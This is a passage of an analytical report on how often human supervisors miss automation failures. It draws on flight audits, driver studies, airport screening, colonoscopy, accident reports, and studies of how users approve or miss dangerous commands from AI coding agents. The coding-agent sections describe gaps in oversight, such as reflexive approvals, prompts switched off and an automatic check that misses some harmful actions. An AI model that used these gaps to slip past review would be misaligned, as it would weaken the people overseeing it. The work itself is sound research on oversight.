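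Crews may fly unusually well with an observer behind them, which the FAA calls "angel" performance. To discourage this, airlines running a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) promise confidentiality and no penalties, and any crew can refuse the observer. The FAA also advises waiting at least a year after a major accident before running a LOSA, because pilots are too sensitive to observers until then. A LOSA probably still undercounts lapses, because crews know they are being watched.

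Observers also rate each crew's monitoring as poor, marginal, good or outstanding. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), crews rated poor or marginal mismanaged three times as many errors as crews rated good or outstanding. Another account from the foundation says twice as many. An error is mismanaged if it leads to another error or leaves the aircraft in an unsafe state, such as flying too slowly. The same observer rates the crew and records its errors, so an observer who has just watched a crew let an error grow is unlikely to rate its monitoring outstanding.

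Counting specific lapses leaves less to the observer's general impression. For Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Berman rode on 60 flights at three airlines and tried to record every departure from procedure, however minor. There were 899, or 15 per flight, and 391 of them were lapses in monitoring. Crews caught or even discussed only 18% of the total. The share they caught depended heavily on the type:

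| Departure from procedure | Recorded | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Poor coordination between the crew and air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Aircraft system set up wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 |
| Using a checklist as instructions instead of as a check on finished work | 48 | 1 |
| Verification left out | 113 | 1 |

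Wrong autopilot settings come closest to testing a supervisor, because the automation is about to do the wrong thing and someone should notice. Crews missed 4 of the 18 (22%), though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%. These were also pilots' mistakes in instructing the autopilot, and a failure of the autopilot itself may be harder to catch. The count excludes errors that both the crew and the observer missed.

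An operator may notice an error and not challenge it. In one FAA training example, a captain sees the first officer run through a checklist from memory, which the rules forbid, and says nothing. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught only 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman take this as a reason to encourage first officers to speak up. In a risk calculation, silence counts as a miss because the error goes uncorrected either way, but better displays won't get a pilot who has already noticed the error to speak up.

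Most of the monitoring lapses were failures to take a precaution, and the automation was usually working. In 140 cases, a pilot made the "one thousand to go" call late or not at all as the aircraft neared its assigned altitude. The autopilot could still level off correctly without the call. In Casner and Schooler's simulator, pilots missed a quarter of similar calls. To compare the two results, an assessor would need to know how many calls were due on the 60 flights. Eight calls per flight would give a failure rate of 29%, and four would give 58%.

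Checklists have the same problem with the denominator. One airline's checklists had 197 items, and the average flight in the study had 3.2 checklist deviations, which suggests an error rate of 1.6%. But a pilot can get an item wrong in several ways, for example by answering without looking. If there are three ways to get each item wrong, the rate is about 0.5%. Dismukes and Berman use this reasoning to estimate that the rate is probably well under 1%.

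The measured share of errors caught depends on the observer. Dismukes and Berman found that 18% were caught, compared with 36% in an earlier LOSA and 63% in a simulator study. They suggest their figure is lower partly because they recorded minor deviations that other observers would probably have ignored.

### Drivers' eyes and hands

A car with partial automation steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Researchers fit cameras to such cars to record where drivers look and what they do with their hands. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 people for about a month. After a month, drivers whose car could keep itself in its lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the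 wheel.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) examined 290 times when drivers switched off Tesla's partial automation. Drivers looked at the road less before taking over than after, and did not make up for it with longer glances ahead.

Cars also monitor their drivers, sometimes crudely. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention. About half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, apparently without turning it hard enough for the car to register. Such a check can also miss inattention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator,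 closed a long investigation of Autopilot, having concluded that the system's checks on drivers' engagement were too weak given how freely drivers could use it.

An assessor cannot use the share of time a driver spends looking at the road to calculate how often the driver will miss a hazard. For example, one driver might repeatedly look ahead for four seconds and away for one, while another looks ahead for 40 seconds and away for ten. Both watch the road 80% of the time. If a hazard appears at a random moment and leaves three seconds to react, the first driver will always look at the road at some point during those three seconds. The second driver will look away for all three seconds 14% of the time, because the hazard can appear in any of the first seven of the ten seconds away, out of a 50-second cycle.

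Even a driver who looks in time may not notice the hazard. A Flight Safety Foundation account describes NASA eye-tracking research in which pilots sometimes looked without seeing, or saw what they expected to see. The second driver's 14% is therefore a minimum, because it counts only hazards the driver had no chance to see.

### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands to complete a programming task, leave a fuller record of supervision than cars do. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve its commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97% and suggests that many users were clicking by reflex.

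That is plausible, but the approval rate doesn't show it. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong. A careful user rejects exactly those 50, while a careless user rejects 50 at random and catches two or three of the wrong ones. Both users approve 95% of the actions, but the careless one misses about 95% of the errors.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

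share rejected = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

The log records only the share of actions that users reject. If users reject 3% of actions and 10% of the actions are wrong, they miss at least 70% of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. If one action in a thousand is wrong, the same 3% rejection rate could go with any miss rate from 0 to 100%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they probably also have more reasons to reject a plan, since it can be sound and still not be what they wanted.

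Habits also differ with experience. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, summarised by Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have replaced approvals with interruptions, since someone who approves every step can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt.

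People who distrusted the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, points out that manual approval was the default. So part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste. The presence or absence of an interruption does not show whether the agent had done anything wrong.

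The approval rate also covers only the actions that a person is asked to approve. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

Some supervision would not appear in an approval log. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out plans with it, monitored it while it ran and reviewed the result afterwards. Because agents' code was hard to review, some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a lot of reading,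 but it misses any errors the tests don't cover.

### Doctors working without the AI

Supervisors also have to take over when the automation fails or is unavailable, and Bainbridge predicted that they would lose the skill to do so. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, doctors examined patients with or without it depending on the date of the examination.

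The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Every doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

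These are detection rates among all patients, and nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. If 40% had one in both periods, the doctors missed 29% of affected patients in the earlier period and 44% in the later one. If fewer of the later patients had one, the doctors may have missed no more than before.

The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods that differed in more than the doctors' exposure to AI. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. They also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with the AI's help, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Having less time or seeing patients with fewer adenomas could explain the drop, although a difference this small could also be chance. A better experiment would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without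 it for several months, and then test everyone without it.

Three months also seems a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the marks and searched less thoroughly when there were none. That habit might fade within weeks, while a loss of skill would probably take longer to repair.

An assessor could use a result like this to estimate how well people work after the automation stops. It doesn't measure how often they catch the AI's mistakes, because the researchers compared only examinations done without AI.

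### False weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners look at an X-ray image of a bag for a few seconds and decide whether someone should search it. Bombs are so rare that an assessor could watch most screeners for a whole career without a bomb ever appearing. Threat Image Projection (TIP) creates test cases by merging a recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener does not know which images the system has altered, but the system keeps a record of them, so it can score each response as a hit or a miss and show the screener the result.

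*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cites earlier figures of about 80% and 90%, so screeners miss roughly 10% to 20% of threats. Under European rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

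With this many demands, assessors can count errors much as Murrell did with meters. At the airport in the study, the system showed each weapon image an average of 376 times in a year. If screeners miss an image 12% of the time, 376 showings are enough to estimate its miss rate to within about three percentage points. The airport can then tell which weapons are hard to recognise, and from which angles.

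The figures for individual screeners are less reliable. Suppose a screener whose true hit rate is 88% sees 30 planted weapons in a month, and the airport requires 80%. Chance alone would put this screener below the minimum in about one month out of 16.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* treats screening as signal detection, so an assessor needs the false alarm rate as well as the hit rate. An airport can estimate that rate from its searches of unaltered bags, excluding the few that contain a prohibited item.

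TIP makes weapons far more common than they naturally are, partly on purpose, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. Because the airport plants weapons every day, the 88% hit rate applies to normal work with TIP, but the rate might change if an airport switched the system off.

Even with the system on, the 88% is misleading if screeners recognise the planted images. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third of the images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or one lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images with a weapon added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with one added to a bag.

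If screeners caught all of the 34% of images that looked wrong, an overall detection rate of 88% would mean they caught only 82% of the realistic ones, missing 18% instead of 12%. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that TIP still serves its purpose because most images look realistic. That seems fair for training and motivation, but a risk calculation requires the rate for realistic images alone.

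### Planted errors in AI output

Researchers have also planted errors for people who review AI output. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of 86%. Because so many testers each saw one planted command, the margin of error is only about two percentage points.

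The experimenters knew which action was wrong, information that the approval log lacked. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Sessions that reached 50 requests may have differed in other ways, such as by having more people who clicked quickly. Still, the drop resembles the growing inattention that Swain and Guttmann had assumed for operators scanning their panels.

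The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. A developer whose command might delete a customer's database would presumably read it more carefully, so 86% is probably too high for important work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automatic check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands.

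In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 harmful actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic's engineers wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The 52 harmful actions came from cases where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test could not include harmful actions that everybody overlooked.

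In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, they planted a defect that passed the automatic checks, so a developer who took passing tests as proof of correct code would have missed it. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants left 43 of 71 such defects (61%) unrepaired.

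Participants were poor judges of their own reviewing. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. An employer who asked reviewers how sure they were would learn little about what they had missed.

The miss rate also ranged from 25% on one task to 92% on another, so an average for "reviewing code" depends mostly on which defects the experimenter chose. The rate fell from 72% in the first three tasks to 49% in the last three. Participants saw how their first solutions had done in between, which may have helped, but so may practice. A visible failure seemed to make people careful only briefly. They missed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure and 10 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from only six people.

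Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes, so their study directly tests whether eye movements can be used in place of counting missed defects. Across all participants, eyes paused less often per minute on tasks where the person fixed the defect. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, the pattern reversed. Time was a better guide. Tasks with a fixed defect averaged 10.8 minutes and the rest averaged 5.8, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

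Reviewers might do better if they read more of what the agent did. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to examine the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and the agents mostly ignored it. The error typically entered in the first fifth of the run. A person who checks only the final result would miss this evidence, though it is also easier to find once the reader knows the run failed.

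Both experiments with human reviewers were one-off tests. An employer could instead plant errors continually, as airports do, but would have to withdraw each one before it did harm. This is simple for a permission request if only the text on the screen is changed, as in Anthropic's experiment. It is harder for code that colleagues may start building on within minutes. Planting errors in a running process can be dangerous, because freezing the tank's displayed level to test the operator would also hide a real overflow.

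The employer would also have to repeat the test whenever the job changed. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for many users. Claude Code now resumes asking for approval only after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People who see so few requests, and only when something already looks suspicious, may read them much more carefully than the testers did.

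### What each measure could add to an error probability

To handle a demand correctly, a supervisor has to look in time, recognise the failure and then do the right thing:

chance of failure = 1 − (looks in time × recognises the failure × acts correctly)

The chance that an operator succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose computer records show that a tank's operator opens the level display in time on 80% of occasions. The chance of failure is then at least 20%, however skilled the operator is. If operators recognise 70% of the planted faults they look at in a replayed shift, and 90% then close the inlet properly in a practical test, the chance of failure is about 50%. The true figure is higher if the planted faults were easier to see than real ones.

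Audits such as LOSA could show how much later checks reduce an error rate, which NRC staff declined to estimate. Crews caught 14 of 18 wrong autopilot settings, so their checks cut the rate of such errors by a factor of 4.5. For late or missing callouts, the factor was only 1.06. Experts' estimated recovery factors of 2 to 20 for control-room crews would have been about right for the autopilot settings but far too optimistic for the callouts.

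| Measure | What it could supply | What the assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-deck audit | How often errors occur, and the share that crews catch | The number of opportunities, and the errors the observer missed |
| Glances or display logs | The chance of looking in time, and so a minimum miss rate | The chance of recognising what is there |
| Approvals and interruptions | How often people intervene | Which actions were wrong |
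| Work without the automation | The chance of doing the job properly after taking over | The chance of noticing that it is necessary |
| Planted errors | A miss rate for errors of that kind | Evidence that real errors are as frequent and as hard to see |

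## What accident and incident reports show

Accident investigators usually know when automation has failed, while field researchers seldom do. Investigators can use logs, recordings and testimony to work out what the automation did, what the supervisor could have seen, and how long the failure went unnoticed. Official investigations of accidents involving a reactor, a ship and a car cover all three in detail.

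### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within about eight seconds, automatic systems had shut down the turbine, opened a relief valve to reduce the rising pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and shut down the reactor. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

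Later that year, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically and poured in 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but the operators cut this to less than 100 because a gauge showed the water level rising in the tank that keeps the system under pressure, and they feared filling the system completely. Much of the reactor core was then uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

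More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in that control room, so even on an ordinary day operators could learn little from a lit alarm.

The crew also missed two status lamps. A separate set of pumps had started up to replace the lost water supply to the steam generators, but someone had earlier left a valve closed on each of their two lines. A maintenance tag hid one of the lamps showing this, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. That miss is consistent with Swain and Guttmann's estimate that operators have a 0.99 probability of missing a wrong status lamp, but it would also be unsurprising if operators missed only half of such lamps.

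The crew found the closed valves after eight minutes, which an assessor could record as a missed failure or a late detection. Hanauer (1982), in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, counts the delay as one of eight human errors in the accident. Three of the eight came before that morning, including running the plant with a relief valve that already leaked, which made it harder to tell when the valve had stuck open. An assessor could therefore count one missed failure, two missed failures, or as many as eight errors.

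### The Royal Majesty's missing satellite signal

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. Within an hour, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading, so the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. Late the next evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt.

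The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second in all, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small display in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The officers plotted the ship's position from this receiver every hour. They all knew what the letters meant, and all testified that they had not seen them. The NTSB says the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, though going by the ship's log it was about 33 and a half.

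The officers took about 33 hourly fixes in that time. If an officer had even a 10% chance of noticing the letters at each fix, independently of the others, the chance of missing them every time would have been about 3%. So either the chance at each fix was lower, or an officer who had overlooked the letters once was likely to overlook them again. Both seem plausible.

The officers relied on an alarm rather than the letters. It sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from one the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both calculations drew on the same speed and heading data, so they always agreed. The alarm had worked during earlier, shorter losses of the satellite signal, when the map on the radar screen also jumped about, so the officers had good reason to expect a warning if the signal was bad. The NTSB calls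 this reliance on the alarm a primary/backup inversion, a term from Wiener and Curry (1980) for people treating a backup warning as their main source of information.

Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system on board, showed the ship's true position when someone checked it after the grounding. In the open sea near Bermuda, the two systems normally agreed to within a mile. The ship drifted off its track by about half a mile an hour on average, so if the drift was steady, they would have differed by more than usual within a few hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them twice on the last afternoon and found a difference of about a mile, which is hard to believe because the error was probably around 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately comparing the two systems to check the ship's position.

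### The backup driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car belonged to the ride-hailing company Uber. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

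| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly, discarding her earlier path each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, then holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looking down |
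| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and they relied on the operator during that second. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with theirs. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped sending a second operator in each car, which left one person as the only backup.

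The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Uber could have discovered this habit earlier, because a camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and in late 2017 she had received an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment in those minutes and left her three seconds to react, the chance that she would have looked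 down for all three was between 2% and 16%, depending on the length of the other six long glances. Before the fatal crash, an assessor could have made the same calculation from recordings of her earlier trips.

### Misses without a denominator

Suppose investigators have described five accidents in which a supervisor missed a particular failure of automation. The miss rate would be 50% if the automation had failed that way ten times and 0.1% if it had failed 5,000 times, but the five reports would look the same in either case.

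Swain and Guttmann's warning about nuclear plants' event reports, which leave out errors that somebody corrects in time, comes down to this:

reported errors = opportunities × HEP × share of errors that nobody corrects in time

If a plant reports two errors in 1,000 days on a task that operators do once a day, the estimated human error probability (HEP) is 0.002. This estimate leaves out errors that operators correct and don't report. If they correct 90% of their errors, the true HEP is 0.02, and if they correct 99%, it is 0.2. Swain and Guttmann wrote that they had no way of estimating the right adjustment.

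In 1979 Joos and colleagues counted the errors of each type that plants had reported over 25 months, and divided by the number of months the plants had been running. They called the results "gross human error probabilities", but these were errors per month. The figures show which types of error were reported most often, but not which tasks people are worst at, since operators may do one task ten times as often as another.

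A supervisor's failure rate is the number of missed faults divided by the number of faults the supervisor needed to catch, and plant records are incomplete for both. If a tank's level sensor sticks for an hour and then frees itself without the operator noticing, the plant records neither the fault nor the miss. If the operator notices and taps the gauge, the fault and the catch may also go unrecorded.

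Reports can be more useful for estimating how often accidents happen. The President's Commission pointed out that American reactors had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years. An accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected in that time, based on the probabilities in WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study. One such accident in 400 reactor-years is consistent with a true frequency anywhere from about one in 70 to one in 16,000. But that frequency combines how often relief valves stick with how often crews fail to notice. The crews would have missed one stuck valve in five if valves had stuck open five times in those years, but only one in fifty if it had happened fifty times.

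Uber's figures have the same gap. Its cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, but neither figure counts the times an operator needed to intervene. The cars also collected more useful data. After taking over, an operator could tag the event as "critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous. Counting those tags would give many of the failures that operators caught. An assessor would still have to search the cars' recordings for failures that operators missed and that happened to do no harm.

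The number of monitoring failures counted depends partly on how investigators assign causes. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. The President's Commission agreed that Three Mile Island would have been a minor incident if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It put much of the blame on training, procedures and control room design. A database search for accidents caused by operators might therefore find Tempe but not Three Mile Island, although operators missed a failure in both.

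### How clear the cues were at the time

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, so the cues that pointed to it stand out. Hanauer, who worked for the American nuclear regulator, admitted that the analyses of Three Mile Island had the benefit of "20/20 hindsight".

The operators saw the same cues mixed in with many others. Suppose a certain sign always appears when a relief valve has stuck open, and also appears on one ordinary day in twenty. If a valve sticks on one day in 10,000, only about one appearance in 500 means a stuck valve. An investigator who starts from the accident finds that the crew ignored the sign. But a crew that had seen it 499 times without a stuck valve would probably have learned to ignore it, much as the operator with the frequency meter had learned to blame the meter.

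The NTSB's findings on the Royal Majesty show how hard it is to judge monitoring consistently. Less than two hours before the grounding, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position well west of the normal shipping lanes. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, because he believed his ship was about 17 miles from that position and the call did not sound urgent. Lookouts also reported red lights that ships in those lanes do not normally see, and later discoloured water ahead. The NTSB held that, given the lookouts' reports, the officer should have doubted the display and checked his position.

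The officer's belief about where he was could explain all three failures to act. The NTSB had a stronger case about the buoy he could not find. He had expected to see it, and he told the captain he had. A supervisor who looks for a specific confirmation and does not get it has stronger evidence of trouble than one who hears about an unexplained light, though nobody knows how many officers in his place would have checked.

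The NTSB dealt with hindsight more carefully in Tempe. Investigators who went to the site at the same hour of night could see considerably further than the dashboard video suggested. The video shows the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact, which could suggest that nobody would have seen her in time. The investigators also allowed for the bend in the road, since even an attentive driver might not have been looking towards the pedestrian when the radar first detected her. On that basis they estimated two to four seconds instead of 5.6. The estimate still assumes a fully attentive driver, which is a demanding standard for someone on the same loop for the 74th time.

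A more direct check would be to mix the same displays with many ordinary ones, show them to other supervisors, and count how many notice the problem. An experimenter could replay an hour of the ship's voyage in a bridge simulator for 30 officers who did not know what had happened. If 25 missed the letters "SOL" and "DR", the second officer and his colleagues were behaving normally, and retraining a few individuals would do little good.

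### Failures that operators caught

Defenders of human supervisors argue that counting only their misses understates how well they perform. A supervisor who catches 95 out of 100 automation failures will appear in accident reports up to five times for the misses, and perhaps never for the catches.

The same kind of relief valve had stuck open at another American reactor, Davis-Besse, in September 1977. According to the President's Commission, operators closed a second valve behind it after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. At Three Mile Island that took well over two hours. Someone who had read only about Three Mile Island would think worse of operators than someone who had read about both. Two cases are too few to estimate how often operators miss such a failure, because one miss in two cases is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

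The rescue at Davis-Besse is also less impressive given that the operators there made the same mistake of interfering with the emergency pumps, apparently because they too saw a rising water level. They had more room for error because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core at Davis-Besse would have been uncovered.

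Accident reports sometimes mention in passing other problems that operators caught. The Royal Majesty's officers had repeatedly dealt with brief losses of the satellite signal, and had found by trial and error that they should change the autopilot's mode before acknowledging the alarm. Otherwise, the autopilot accepted the bad position. Few people outside the ship would have heard of this without the grounding.

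Uber's records for the 18 months before the Tempe crash list 37 other crashes and incidents with test cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In another, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. The operator probably prevented a worse crash, and the event is on the list only because the test car hit the parked one.

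About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car alerted its operator that it was about to stop driving itself, and she took control three seconds later. On the same trip, she missed a failure that came without an alert. Two events can't show how much the alert mattered, but they fit the other cases, including the Royal Majesty, whose officers coped only when the alarm sounded.

Accident reports alone are not enough to decide whether to keep a human supervisor. If supervisors miss half of all dangerous failures, the reports will describe many inattentive people, yet removing the supervisors would double the number of accidents, assuming that nothing replaced them and that they caused none themselves. Reports of rescues alone would make supervisors look infallible. To measure the miss rate in its own operations, a company has to find failures in a way that does not depend on whether the supervisor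 noticed them. For example, if reviewers found 200 failures in the automation's logs, and operators had acted on 190 of them in time, the miss rate would be 5%.

### Failures that nobody had listed

Reports are poor sources of error rates, but they can describe failures that no analyst had listed. The Royal Majesty's receiver marked its data when they were invalid. The autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose designers had not programmed it to read that mark. They expected a receiver without satellites to send blank positions or stop sending. An engineer who examined either device alone could easily have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in how the two worked together. The crew had to notice by eye that the position data were invalid, which the autopilot should have detected.

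The NTSB concluded, however, that a failure analysis of the whole system, in which engineers trace the effects of each way a part can fail, would probably have exposed the problem in advance. The President's Commission found that WASH-1400 had already examined errors like those in the Three Mile Island accident, but that the regulator had made no systematic use of it. Babcock & Wilcox and the regulator had also both investigated the Davis-Besse incident, but neither told other plants what operators should do in such an event.

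Investigators can also show where an assessor should start measuring. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The camera also produces a record of the operator's attention, which Uber had seldom looked at before.

An analyst who had read these reports would check whether the light for the tank's valve shows the valve's position or only the last command, and whether the level gauge's alarm compares the reading with a second sensor or with a number derived from the same sensor. A trainer could then stage both faults in a simulator, with other crews and a known number of demands. Trainers have used incidents this way before. The crews in the American simulator study, for example, had practised on the open valve.
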